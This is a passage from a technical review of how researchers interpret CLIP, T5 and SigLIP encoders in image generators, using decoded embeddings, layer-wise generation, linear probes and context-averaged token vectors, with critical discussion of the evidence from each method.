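Classification accuracy is also a rough guide to which components matter for image generation. A component can encode a scene's lighting or an object's position without helping CLIP tell a dog from a deer. Replacing its output with its average would leave accuracy unchanged, so a study that judges importance by accuracy would class the component as unimportant.

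Findings about the image encoder apply more directly to unCLIP, which generates images from image embeddings. A researcher can encode a photograph of an object with a misleading label and see whether unCLIP's decoder draws the object or the word.

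## What do images generated from encoder embeddings reveal?

In the DALL-E 2 paper, Ramesh and colleagues used CLIP to classify photographs of a Granny Smith apple, one plain and the others with a word on the apple, as "Granny Smith", "iPod" or "pizza". For the plain apple, CLIP assigned "Granny Smith" a probability of 100 per cent. For the apple marked "iPod", it assigned 99.98 per cent to "iPod" and 0.02 per cent to "Granny Smith". Yet when the decoder generated pictures from the embedding of that photograph, they usually showed apples and never showed an iPod.

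Researchers can use the generator in this way to examine the encoder. Unlike a probe, it can reveal things nobody thought to test for. The difficulty is that the generator always draws a complete picture, filling in whatever the embedding leaves unspecified.

### Why the label and the picture disagree

CLIP's probabilities depend on a few dot products. Let $z$ be the image embedding, scaled to length 1, and let $v_{\text{iPod}}$ and $v_{\text{apple}}$ be the embeddings of the two labels. Then

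$$\log\frac{p(\text{iPod})}{p(\text{apple})} = e^{t}\; z\cdot\big(v_{\text{iPod}} - v_{\text{apple}}\big)$$

The ratio of 99.98 to 0.02 is about 5,000, and its natural logarithm is 8.5. In most trained CLIP models the scale $e^{t}$ is close to 100, so a difference of about 0.085 between the two dot products is enough to give one label nearly all the probability. The probability reflects which label is slightly closer, and it depends on $z$ along only one direction in a 1,024-dimensional space.

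Most of an image embedding lies outside the directions of its captions' embeddings. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine between photograph and caption embeddings in another CLIP model. It averaged 0.25 for photographs and their own captions, and 0.10 for photographs and unrelated captions. The square of a cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so only about 6 per cent of the squared length of a photograph's embedding lies along its caption's embedding. Some of the remainder is an offset that all images share. The rest can contain information that distinguishes an apple with writing on it from an iPod, and the decoder can use this information because it was trained on images paired with their embeddings.

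So the embedding still contained the apple, and anyone who had predicted the picture from CLIP's top label would have been wrong.

The way Ramesh and colleagues made the pictures complicates the result a little. They describe an image by its embedding $z$ and a noise array $x_T$, which they find by running the denoising process backwards from the photograph. If the decoder starts from $x_T$ and adds no fresh noise, it reproduces the photograph. Raising a setting called $\eta$ adds more fresh noise at each step, which produces variations. As $\eta$ rises, only the content in $z$ should stay the same. In variations of a surrealist painting, the clock and the style remained. But $x_T$ comes from the photograph of the apple, so it may carry some of the apple into the variations unless the fresh noise overwhelms it. Decoding $z$ from unrelated noise would be a cleaner test.

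### Pictures from 20 to 320 components

Ramesh and colleagues also decoded simplified embeddings. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. If $\mu$ is the average embedding and $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are these directions, the version of $z$ with $k$ components is

$$z_k = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\big((z-\mu)\cdot p_j\big)\,p_j$$

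With 319 of the 1,024 components, the average squared error was below 1 per cent. Other CLIP models may need more components, because OpenAI trained this one with sharpness-aware minimisation, which greatly reduced the number of directions in use.

The researchers generated pictures from 20, 30, 40, 80, 120, 160, 200 and 320 components, keeping the seed fixed. The early components determined what kinds of object were in the scene, and the later ones determined their shapes and exact form. In one example, the first few components indicated food and perhaps a container, and later ones turned these into tomatoes and a bottle.

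Only the embedding changed from one picture to the next, so the sequence is good evidence that the added components affect the image. Single pictures are harder to interpret. With 20 components, the rest of the embedding is set to its average, but the decoder must still draw a definite image. The container might be in the 20 components, or the decoder might have added it because containers often stand next to food. The order from coarse to fine is unsurprising, since the method puts the largest differences between images first, and the kind of object is probably one of them.

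### Drawing from the middle of the text encoder

Stable Diffusion works from a text encoder, so there is no image embedding to decode. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, instead generated pictures from the text encoder's intermediate layers. Let $h^{l}$ be the vectors at all positions after layer $l$ of an encoder with $L$ layers, and let $\mathrm{ln}_f$ be the normalisation that the encoder applies at the end. The usual image and the image for layer $l$ are

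$$I = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(h^{L})\big), \qquad I_l = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(h^{l})\big)$$

The method runs the prompt through the encoder's first $l$ layers, skips the rest, normalises the vectors and passes them all, including those at the padding positions, to the generator. It can work without extra training because each layer adds to the existing vectors, so vectors from the middle of the encoder resemble those at the end. Language-model researchers had used the same idea since 2020 in the "logit lens", which turns intermediate vectors into predicted words.

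Toker and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses an open reproduction of CLIP, and to DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They generated pictures from every fourth layer, using four seeds per prompt. Human annotators and GPT-4V answered about 66,560 yes-or-no questions on the pictures, such as whether a given object appeared. The main results cover only prompts for which all the final-layer pictures were correct. The layer numbers below are for the text-only T5, and CLIP's pattern was similar except where noted.

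| Prompt type | Layers where correct pictures emerge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| one object | 4 to 16 | "A cow", by layer 8 |
| one object with a colour | 16 to 20 | "A yellow dolphin", at layer 16 |
| two objects with colours | 20 to 24 | "A pink snail and an orange donut", at layer 24 |

For compound prompts, the right objects and colours often appeared at earlier layers than the right combination. With "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the final layer put the cake on the cloud. Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts" without clear relations between them. In 11.9 per cent of a set of two-noun captions, the pictures generated from T5 showed one object at an early layer, but the other object replaced it at a later layer.

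The two encoders differed in which noun appeared at an earlier layer. In "a cat on a chair", "cat" is the head noun and "chair" depends on it grammatically. With T5, the head noun appeared earlier in just over half of the prompts, whether it came first in the sentence (50.8 per cent) or second (51.6 per cent). With CLIP, the noun mentioned first tended to appear at an earlier layer, whatever its grammatical role (58.4 and 54.9 per cent). The researchers suggest that the training objectives may be responsible. Another possible reason is that CLIP's text encoder, unlike T5's, processes text only from left to right.

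Rare concepts needed more layers than common ones to appear in the images. Toker and colleagues classed animals as common if their Wikipedia pages had at least 1,500 views a day, and uncommon if they had fewer than 800. Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8 of 24, while uncommon ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly needed the top layers. T5's images showed first an unspecified animal, then a mammal, then the right species. With CLIP, the first meaningful image already looked much like the final animal. For 30 celebrities, a person appeared first, and recognisable facial features appeared only in the last layers.

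If a picture generated from layer 8 shows the wrong animal for "dik-dik", or the wrong object in pink, that is only weak evidence that the information is missing at that layer. The vectors that enter the first layer already contain every word of the prompt and its position, so the whole prompt can be recovered before the encoder has done anything. Over the layers, the encoder converts this information into a form that this generator can use. The final normalisation, for example, adds no information about the prompt, but pictures generated without it were meaningless. If several seeds do produce a dik-dik from layer 8, that is strong evidence that the vectors there specify one.

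Final pictures failed for between 10 and 25 per cent of prompts in most categories. Among simple prompts, about 80 per cent of these failures had a correct picture at some earlier layer. This does not by itself show that the later layers ruined a good representation, because DeepFloyd's six earlier pictures are six more chances to succeed. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of being right, 82 per cent of the failures would include an early success by luck alone. The pictures are not independent, so this comparison is rough, but the 80 per cent figure needs a baseline of this kind. Early successes were rarer for prompts with two coloured objects, and very rare for famous people and unfamiliar animals, probably because the encoder had little information about them at any layer.

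### Isolating one attention head

*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) applied Diffusion Lens to the image encoder of Kandinsky 2.2, which, like DALL-E 2, generates images from CLIP image embeddings. For eight ImageNet photographs, the generated images began to resemble the input only around layer 30 of the encoder's 48, whereas Toker and colleagues had obtained meaningful images from a text encoder's earliest layers.

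Diffusion Lens worked poorly for individual heads. When the researchers decoded what a single head adds, many heads produced similar images unrelated to the photograph. A few heads in late layers were exceptions, including one that produced something like a snake. A head's output is only a small part of the vector the decoder normally receives, so on its own it is even less like the decoder's usual input than an intermediate layer's output is.

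Their alternative, the Diffusion Steering Lens, keeps the rest of the network running. They first run the encoder on an image of random noise and record everything it computes. Then they change the output $x^{*}$ that the chosen head gave for the noise image towards its output $x$ for the photograph:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x^{*} + \alpha\,(x - x^{*}), \qquad \alpha = 100$$

All later heads and MLPs keep their outputs for the noise image, so the change can reach the final embedding only directly. The decoder then generates an image from that embedding. Images were noisy at low $\alpha$ and stable when $\alpha$ was above 10.

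To check the pictures, the team placed a flower over ImageNet photographs and used a vision-language model to identify the heads whose pictures showed mainly a flower. When they ablated those heads one after another, the encoder's output moved back towards its output for the photograph without the flower. The shift was larger than with random heads, and almost as large as when they chose heads by directly measuring the effect of removing each one. This is a good test because it measures a distance between embeddings, which does not depend on how the decoder renders images. In another test, ablating heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the output more, although some such heads had little effect, perhaps because other heads compensated.

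The method shows a head's direct contribution but omits its effect through later layers. Setting $\alpha$ to 100 makes the difference between photograph and noise a hundred times its normal size, larger than any real image would produce. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that this steering may change the content and that the decoder can introduce artefacts.

### What the generator adds

In all these methods, details in the decoded image may come from the decoder rather than the embedding. A decoder trained on images and their embeddings learns, approximately, the distribution $p(x \mid z)$ of images $x$ that have embedding $z$, so it fills in whatever $z$ does not specify with what was typical in its training data. If every picture decoded from an apple's embedding has a stem, the embedding may encode the stem, or the decoder may have learned that apples have stems. Changing the seed does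 not distinguish these explanations, because every seed samples from the same learned distribution. A better check is to change the photograph, for example by removing the stem, and see whether the decoded pictures change too. Results from truncated embeddings and intermediate layers may also be unreliable because the generator never received such inputs in training.

Shirahama and colleagues tried to reduce the generator's influence by searching for a picture that has the right embedding. They run Stable Diffusion with an empty prompt. At each step they estimate the finished picture $\hat{x}_t$, encode it with CLIP's image encoder $f$, and measure its distance from a target embedding $f_s$. They then adjust the predicted noise to reduce the distance:

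$$\epsilon' = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + w\,\nabla_{z_t}\lVert f(\hat{x}_t) - f_s\rVert^2$$

Here $z_t$ is Stable Diffusion's noisy latent and $w$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Generating one picture takes almost two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card.

For each of 200 photographs, the generated picture's embedding was closer to the target embedding than that of any other photograph in the dataset. In a repeat run, the average squared distance from the target was 0.06 for photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 0.09 for ImageNet, while the nearest real photographs were at 1.30 and 1.24. Three graduate students compared the pictures with the originals and found the main objects recognisable in about 90 per cent of cases. However, the pictures were often unrealistic. One wolf's body parts were in the wrong places, and a picture generated from a photograph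 of a grey fox was unrecognisable.

Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP's image encoder is not very sensitive to anatomy and has only an immature concept of a grey fox. The pictures show that CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to a normal wolf and a malformed one. They don't establish whether it is insensitive to anatomy in ordinary photographs, because the search accepts any picture with the right embedding, and that may include many odd pictures no camera would take. Stable Diffusion may also have contributed to the wolf's deformities, and the researchers accept that their decoder needs improvement.

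A comparison using ResNet-50, an image classifier, as the encoder gives some idea of how much a trained decoder adds. The trained decoder's pictures looked plausible, but their average squared distance from the target was 277, compared with 8.6 for the search and 71 for the nearest real photograph. In the encoder's embedding space, the decoder's pictures were therefore further from the original, on average, than a different photograph was. Trained decoders can make an embedding seem to specify a more natural scene than it does, while the search can make the scene seem more deformed.

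The search failed when it started from caption embeddings. The pictures looked nothing like the photographs the captions described, although their cosine similarity with the caption was 0.60, far above the 0.25 of the real photographs. After the researchers rescaled the caption embeddings to the usual length of image embeddings, objects such as a building or a black train were barely recognisable. They conclude that no real images lie near the captions in CLIP's space. By contrast, DALL-E 2's decoder produced reasonable pictures when Ramesh and colleagues gave it a text embedding along with the caption, so the decoder must have supplied much of the picture itself.

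Quite different embeddings can also produce similar images. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) compresses CLIP text features, reconstructs them and gives the result to Stable Diffusion. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.82 with the originals, so about a third of their squared length was orthogonal to the originals, but the images kept the key content.

### Generators that work in an encoder's feature space

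Some recent systems generate the features of an image encoder and then turn them into pixels. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion transformer to generate a grid of 256 SigLIP-2 vectors with 1,152 numbers each, and a separate decoder converts the grid into an image. These vectors serve the same role as the latents in Stable Diffusion.

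Such systems allow a direct test of what the features leave out, by encoding a photograph, decoding it and comparing the result with the original. The decoder was trained on exactly this kind of input, which removes one part of the confound. A standard measure of similarity is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is $10\log_{10}(1/\mathrm{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared error, so 10 decibels more means a tenth of the error. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for several encoders, including DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, and MAE, which was trained to fill in missing parts of images.

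| Encoder | PSNR (decibels) | Components needed for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-B | 19.10 | 460 of 768 |
| DINOv2-L | 17.34 | 672 of 1,024 |
| MAE-B | 28.13 | 103 of 768 |
| DINOv2-L, retrained for reconstruction | 29.12 | 129 of 1,024 |

At 19.10 decibels, the typical pixel is off by about 11 per cent of the brightness range, and at 29.12 by about 3.5 per cent. MAE's result shows that a decoder can reproduce an image well without changing the encoder, if the encoder's features contain the detail. The poor results for SigLIP2 and DINOv2 therefore come mostly from the encoders. Feng and colleagues list text, fine textures and small objects among the details lost. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) add in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* that such features often lack information about colour.

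But some of the loss comes from the decoder. Tong and colleagues measured reconstructions by FID, where lower is better. On images of rendered text, their SigLIP-2 decoder scored 2.41 after training on web and synthetic images, and 1.62 once they added images of text to its training data. The encoder was the same both times, so its features contained information about the letters that the first decoder had not learned to use. FLUX's autoencoder was still much better, at 0.64. A detail that a decoder fails to reproduce may therefore still be in the features, and testing can only show that the decoders tried so far don't recover it.

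Invented detail need not worsen a decoder's FID if it looks realistic, but it lowers the PSNR, which compares each picture with its original. In *Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a decoder working from DINOv2 features had about the same FID as an ordinary autoencoder but a clearly lower PSNR. This suggests that the decoder was replacing lost detail with plausible detail, as expected from the confound.

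The missing detail is often still present earlier in the encoder. *DecQ* (2026) describes it as gradually lost across the layers, and improves reconstruction by also reading from intermediate layers. Encoders lose this detail because of what they learned to do, and they can also learn to keep it. Zhang and colleagues retrained DINOv2 to preserve pixel detail while staying close to its original features, and PSNR rose to 28.79, compared with 26.18 for the ordinary autoencoder.

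When Zhang and colleagues generated new images from text in DINOv2's feature space, objects were distorted far more than the reconstructions had led them to expect. They argue that the diffusion model produces combinations of features that no real image has, which the pixel decoder never saw in training. Suppose the features $x$ have $h$ dimensions but really vary in only $l$ of them, so that $x = Qu$ for some shorter vector $u$ and a fixed matrix $Q$ with orthonormal columns. Mixing in noise $\epsilon$ gives $x_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$. The model has to predict $\epsilon - x$, and the best prediction is

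$$v_x(x_t) = Q\,v_u(Q^{\top}x_t) + \frac{1}{t}\,(I - QQ^{\top})\,x_t$$

where $v_u$ is the best prediction for $u$ alone. The second term is pure noise from the unused dimensions, and the model must spend capacity on copying it. In a toy experiment with two-dimensional data placed in eight dimensions, a model trained in eight dimensions produced many more stray points than one trained in two.

The mathematics is sound, but it may not describe these encoders. Feng and colleagues found that unmodified DINOv2 features spread over most of their dimensions, and that the spread shrinks sharply after retraining for reconstruction. This weakens the explanation but does not refute it, because a curved surface can extend in many directions and still have few dimensions. Whatever the cause, a distorted object in such a system may come from the diffusion model, so it should not count as evidence about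 the encoder.

Tong and colleagues found that generating in feature space worked better than using an ordinary autoencoder, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Both used GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear. Tong and colleagues' SigLIP-2 system scored 49.5, compared with 39.6 for an otherwise matching system with FLUX's autoencoder. The studies used different encoders, autoencoders and training set-ups, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues' feature-space system learned faster at first and then stalled, but in Tong and colleagues' experiments the advantage lasted through long fine-tuning.

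The reconstruction results are clearer, and they show a limit on what encoder features can explain. If SigLIP-2's features do not record the exact shape of small letters or the weave of a cloth, then the decoder adds those details when they appear sharply in an image generated from the features.

### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

The methods so far use the encoder's vectors, but a well-known 2022 claim about DALL-E 2's internals rested on prompts and pictures alone. The system drew garbled text when a prompt called for writing. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", then used the garbled words from the picture as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced bugs or pests in about half of the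 images. A prompt in which the bird string was "eating" the bug string sometimes produced birds eating bugs. Daras and Dimakis concluded that the garbled text was not random and revealed a vocabulary that the model had developed.

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, objected that small changes to the prompt changed what the strings seemed to mean. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, adding "3D render" to the bug string produced images of sea-related things, and adding "cartoons" produced images of grandmothers. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* quotes his best guess, which was random chance, or possibly that the bird string resembles a Latin species name. He conceded that it was odd for that string to produce birds every time. Daras replied that the vocabulary was robust in easy prompts but not in hard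 ones, and that it did not need to work every time as an adversarial attack. He argued that even one success in ten would be a security problem.

That reply defends a weaker claim than the original. A string that reliably produces birds is interesting, and useful for getting round prompt filters, but it need not be a word in a vocabulary. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that the bird string works but rejected its connection with the text in the pictures. He argued that DALL-E 2 assembles letters and parts of letters without spelling consistently, so its "secret words" are random strings that differ every time.

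Daras and Dimakis also tried many strings and report that robust ones were hard to find. DALL-E 2 draws something for any input, as The Conversation pointed out in an article on the dispute, so a search through enough nonsense will turn up strings that happen to give a consistent subject. Showing that the garbled text carries meaning would require comparing it with random strings of similar length and spelling, and having people judge the pictures without knowing which kind of string produced each one.

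Daras and Dimakis conjectured more specifically that CLIP's text encoder places the bird string close to the word "bird". The Conversation suggested a related explanation, that the tokenizer cuts "Apoploe" into pieces that also occur in words such as "Apodidae", the Latin name of a family of birds. Both claims are about the encoder, so they can't be settled by looking at generated images. Someone with access to the model could measure how far the string's embedding is from those of "bird" and other words, then replace individual tokens to see which ones the birds depend on. Daras and Dimakis couldn't run these tests because they could only send prompts to DALL-E 2 through OpenAI's interface.

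## How much of the prompt's meaning does the encoder supply?

To draw "a white box on a black box", a text-to-image system needs information about what a box looks like and which colour belongs to which box. Either the encoder or the generator could supply this information. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) argue in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* that the meaning comes from the CLIP encoder, and that the diffusion process only decodes it into a picture. Spingarn and colleagues argue instead that diffusion transformers mostly need just the words and their order from the encoder, and interpret the sentence themselves.

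### Predicting how people rate a bear

Braunstein and colleagues used a dataset of 1,000 nouns for concrete things, which people had rated from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes. A bear might get a 5 for "is it dangerous?" and a 1 for "is it lightweight?". The researchers gave Stable Diffusion each noun as a one-word prompt and recorded the vectors at every layer of CLIP's text encoder and at the U-Net's output and bottleneck (the middle layer, where the grid is smallest). They recorded the U-Net vectors at all 50 denoising steps, with 50 random seeds per noun.

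They then fitted a linear probe for each attribute at each of these places. Let $x_i$ be the vector for noun $i$, compressed by principal component analysis, and let $y_{ij}$ be the human rating of that noun on attribute $j$. Ridge regression finds the weights $\beta_j$ and the constant $c_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(y_{ij} - x_i^{\top}\beta_j - c_j\big)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert\beta_j\rVert^2$$

The penalty $\alpha$ keeps the weights small, which helps the probe with nouns it was not fitted on. The researchers fitted each probe on 800 nouns and tested it on the other 200, rotating the groups so that every noun was in the test group once. They measured error as the root mean squared error (RMSE), in rating points.

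To check that a probe did better than chance, they shuffled the human ratings among the nouns 2,500 times and counted how often the probe's predictions fitted the shuffled ratings better than the real ones:

$$p = \frac{\#\{\text{shuffles with a lower RMSE}\} + 1}{2{,}500 + 1}$$

Nearly all the probes had $p$ below 0.05, including 99.74 per cent even for the final latents. The average error was lowest after CLIP's last layer and significantly higher at every step in both parts of the U-Net. At the U-Net's output it rose over the early steps and then levelled off. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP determines the human-like meaning and that the U-Net adds none.

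### What single nouns and linear probes can show

The probe results are good evidence that CLIP's vector for "bear" contains much of what people know about bears. The test nouns were new to the probes, so the probes could not have memorised them. But the researchers did not try a text-only encoder such as T5, which might have done as well, since people also write about which animals are dangerous.

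The comparison with the U-Net is weaker evidence. The system computes the latent $Z$ from CLIP's output $C$ and a random seed, and it computes $C$ from the noun $T$. Each noun has fixed ratings $Y$, so the information about the ratings can only shrink along the way:

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;T)$$

CLIP turns the word "bear" into a vector from which a linear probe can predict the ratings, but it adds no information about bears that the word did not already identify. The finding is therefore that the U-Net does not make the ratings easier to predict with a linear probe. This is unsurprising for the latent, because a linear probe has a fixed weight for each grid position and so has trouble detecting a tail that is on the left in one picture and on the right in the next. The U-Net may also have learned what a bear's fur and posture look like without this affecting a probe for danger.

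Braunstein and colleagues also measured how "entangled" the attributes are. Two attributes are entangled in the human data if their ratings across nouns are more similar, or more opposed, than expected by chance. They are entangled in the model if the same is true of their probe weights $\beta_j$ and $\beta_{j'}$. Both comparisons use cosine similarity.

| Vectors probed | Entangled only in the probes | Entangled only in human ratings | Same in both |
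|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% |
| U-Net bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% |
| U-Net output | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% |

The paper reads CLIP's low first figure as a sign that CLIP separates attributes better than the U-Net does, and often better than people do. But in the last column, the U-Net's output matches human ratings most closely, which fits poorly with the claim that meaning is most human-like in CLIP.

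The whole pattern may come from the number of principal components. The researchers chose about 120 for CLIP, and searched between 600 and 1,100 for the bottleneck and between 1,550 and 1,950 for the output. The cosine of two unrelated vectors with $D$ entries varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. Two attributes count as positively entangled if the cosine of their weights exceeds about 0.15 with 120 components, but only about 0.04 with 1,750. A cosine of 0.1 would count as chance in CLIP but as entanglement in the U-Net, so the share of entangled pairs would rise from CLIP to the output even if the cosines were equally large everywhere.

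Comparisons between attributes have a similar problem, because RMSE depends on how much the ratings vary. The probes had lower errors for non-spatial attributes, such as "do you love it?", than for spatial ones, such as "does it have corners?", and lower errors than average for attributes of living things. Hardly any of the nouns name things with feathers, though, so a probe that always predicts 1 for "does it have feathers?" has a small error. The probe for feathers on CLIP's output failed the permutation test in at least one group of nouns, as did those for "is it a person?", "is it a specific gender?" and "is it dense?".

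The most important limit is that the prompts were single nouns, which have no word order, no relations and no adjective to attach to the right object. Braunstein and colleagues tested whether CLIP represents what a word stands for, but their results don't show which part of the system determines how several words fit together.

### Removing the rest of the sentence

Spingarn and colleagues studied longer prompts by removing context from the encoder's vectors. In an ordinary embedding, the vector for "box" in "a white box on a black box" can contain information about "white". They replaced that vector with an average of vectors for "box" from unrelated sentences, mostly image captions. They built three versions, each removing less context than the one before.

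The bag of tokens averages each token's encoding over sentences that contain it, regardless of its position. This loses information about some words as well as about the sentence, because tokenizers split many words into pieces. T5's tokenizer splits about 32 per cent of the words in MS-COCO captions. "Housework" and "workhouse" both become "house" and "work", so the two words have the same bag of tokens.

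The bag of words handles a word that the tokenizer splits by averaging only over sentences that contain the whole word. But it still produces the same set of vectors for "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box".

The bag of position-tagged words averages only over sentences in which the word stands at the same position as in the prompt. If $E(s)_i$ is the encoder's vector at position $i$ of sentence $s$, and $S_{w,i}$ is a set of sentences with word $w$ at that position, the new vector is

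$$\bar e(w,i) = \frac{1}{|S_{w,i}|}\sum_{s \in S_{w,i}} E(s)_i$$

"White" is now represented by the average for second words in the first prompt and the average for sixth words in the second. This difference can help the generator only if the vectors record position. To test whether they do, the researchers compared 230,000 token vectors with the averages for each position, and most were closest to the average for their own position. The vector for "box" still contains no information about the colour next to it in this prompt. It may contain information about the words that typically surround "box" in captions, because averaging removes only what varies.

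### How well the pictures follow the prompt

The researchers generated images from the full and the altered embeddings with Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and a small version of FLUX.2, all diffusion transformers. They had Gemma-3, a vision-language model, compare each pair of images without being told which embedding produced which image. They first asked it whether one image followed the prompt significantly better and, if so, which one. The non-inferiority rate is the percentage of pairs in which Gemma-3 rated the image from the altered embedding better or found no clear difference.

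The rate ranged from 31 to 55 per cent with the bag of tokens and from 41 to 69 per cent with the bag of words, across the three models and three sets of prompts. The sets were DrawBench (difficult prompts that Google wrote for Imagen), GenEval and captions from MS-COCO. The table gives the rates for position-tagged words, and its last columns cover two harder kinds of prompt.

| Model | DrawBench | GenEval | MS-COCO | Long prompts | Written text in the image |
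|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 62.7 | 68.6 | 70.5 | 47.2 | 27 |
| FLUX.1 | 55.9 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 57.0 | 37 |
| FLUX.2 | 54.0 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 41.5 | 24 |

For comparison, the full embedding's non-inferiority rate against position-tagged words was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. Position made the largest difference on long prompts, where the plain bag of words reached only 14 to 19 per cent. In a study with 25 people, participants saw no significant advantage for either image on 63 per cent of the DrawBench prompts and 60 per cent of the GenEval prompts.

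The failures with written text occur because a word in quotation marks gets a different vector from the same word without them, and the averages remove this difference. So the generators use context at least to recognise which words to write. Spingarn and colleagues also suggest treating idioms as units, since an idiom's meaning is not in its separate words.

A high non-inferiority rate can hide failures, because the judge's instructions put two poor images in the same category as two good ones. Stable Diffusion 3 gets only 27.8 per cent of GenEval's position questions right even with the full embedding, and removing context does not worsen the result where it would have failed anyway. GenEval's own scores avoid this problem by checking each image separately. With position-tagged words, Stable Diffusion 3's score fell only from 66.0 to 63.9 and FLUX.1's rose from 70.4 to 70.7, but FLUX.2's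 fell from 82.3 to 71.3. FLUX.2 was the best of the three at following prompts, and most of its loss was on prompts with two objects (from 92.7 to 58.9) and on attribute binding (from 66.8 to 49.5). Gemma-3 rated FLUX.2's full-embedding image better in 33.1 per cent of the GenEval pairs and worse in 3.1 per cent.

The results are strong evidence that the generators in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 don't need the encoder's information about how the words relate to each other. They don't establish that the generators ignore this information when it is available. If the encoder and the generator can each determine that the top box is white, removing either source leaves the picture unchanged. The attention maps have the same limit. With position-tagged words for "a photo of a green backpack left to a yellow suitcase", FLUX.1's attention to "green" was diffuse at first and settled on the backpack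 as the picture formed. This shows the generator linking "green" to the backpack when the encoder has not already done so.

These findings are compatible with those of Braunstein and colleagues. The averaged vector for "bear" has still passed through the whole encoder, so it probably contains most of what their probes found. The encoder may supply the meanings of words while the generator combines them. But Braunstein and colleagues studied a U-Net, and U-Nets responded very differently to averaged vectors.

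### Are averaged vectors merely unfamiliar to U-Nets?

On DrawBench, position-tagged words had a non-inferiority rate of 0.2 per cent with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4 per cent with SDXL. The images did not reflect the prompts and looked much alike. Spingarn and colleagues infer that U-Nets depend on the encoder to interpret the sentence, while diffusion transformers can do so without it.

A U-Net that could use the words but not their relations should at least draw boxes, perhaps in the wrong colours. Toker and colleagues got pictures like this when they generated images from the middle layers of Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder. The averaged vectors instead produced pictures unrelated to the prompt, which suggests that the U-Nets could not use those vectors at all.

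Part of the reason may be that the researchers filled the unused positions with the vectors of an empty prompt. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL use only CLIP text encoders, which process the prompt from left to right, so the vectors after the last word can contain information about the whole prompt. If these U-Nets get much of their content from those vectors, the replacement removed it. The three diffusion transformers all have T5 or Qwen3 as an encoder, so the comparison changes the encoder as well as the generator.

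Unfamiliar input can make an image generator's results much worse even when no information is missing. In *i1*, a study of design choices for image generators, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion transformer only on long captions. It scored 0.17 on GenEval's short prompts. Repeating each prompt 12 times, which adds no meaning, raised the score to 0.49, and using a language model to expand the prompts into paragraphs raised it to 0.73.

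Spingarn and colleagues removed the difference in encoders by training a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, each with 30 million parameters, on vectors from the same frozen T5. The 10,000 training images were 32 pixels wide and showed two coloured shapes side by side, with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". With position-tagged words, the non-inferiority rate was 67.56 per cent for the transformer and 26.27 per cent for the U-Net.

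The architecture seems to matter when the encoder is the same. But 26 per cent is far from SDXL's near-total failure, which suggests that CLIP or the treatment of the unused positions contributed to that failure. The experiment also had only 288 possible prompts, with about 35 images for each. A generator could learn each prompt's embedding as a single pattern, without learning how colour words and shape words combine, and then fail on any altered version. The U-Net may have been more likely to learn this way, and a larger set of prompts might have prevented it.

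A better test of unfamiliarity is to train a U-Net on context-free vectors from the start. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained 27 generators with the U-Net design of Stable Diffusion 2, changing only the source of the text vectors, and used a vision-language model to score how well the images matched the prompts. One U-Net was trained on vectors from layer 0 of the language model Mistral-7B, before any information has moved between tokens. It scored 0.375, compared with 0.675 for a U-Net trained on Mistral's last layer, even though it had been trained on the same kind of vectors it was tested with.

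Mistral adds word positions only in its attention layers, so the layer-0 vectors carry no information about word order. U-Nets trained on position-tagged words might do better. The layer-0 vectors also lack more than word order, since scores fell from 0.763 to 0.499 even on prompts tagged as testing the scene. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes training diffusion transformers on fixed random vectors for each token, with and without position codes, as part of a study of how the generator uses word order and relations.

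The evidence suggests that averaged vectors are partly unfamiliar to U-Nets and that U-Nets also gain more from context. How much each factor contributes is unknown.

### Why better encoders still help in training

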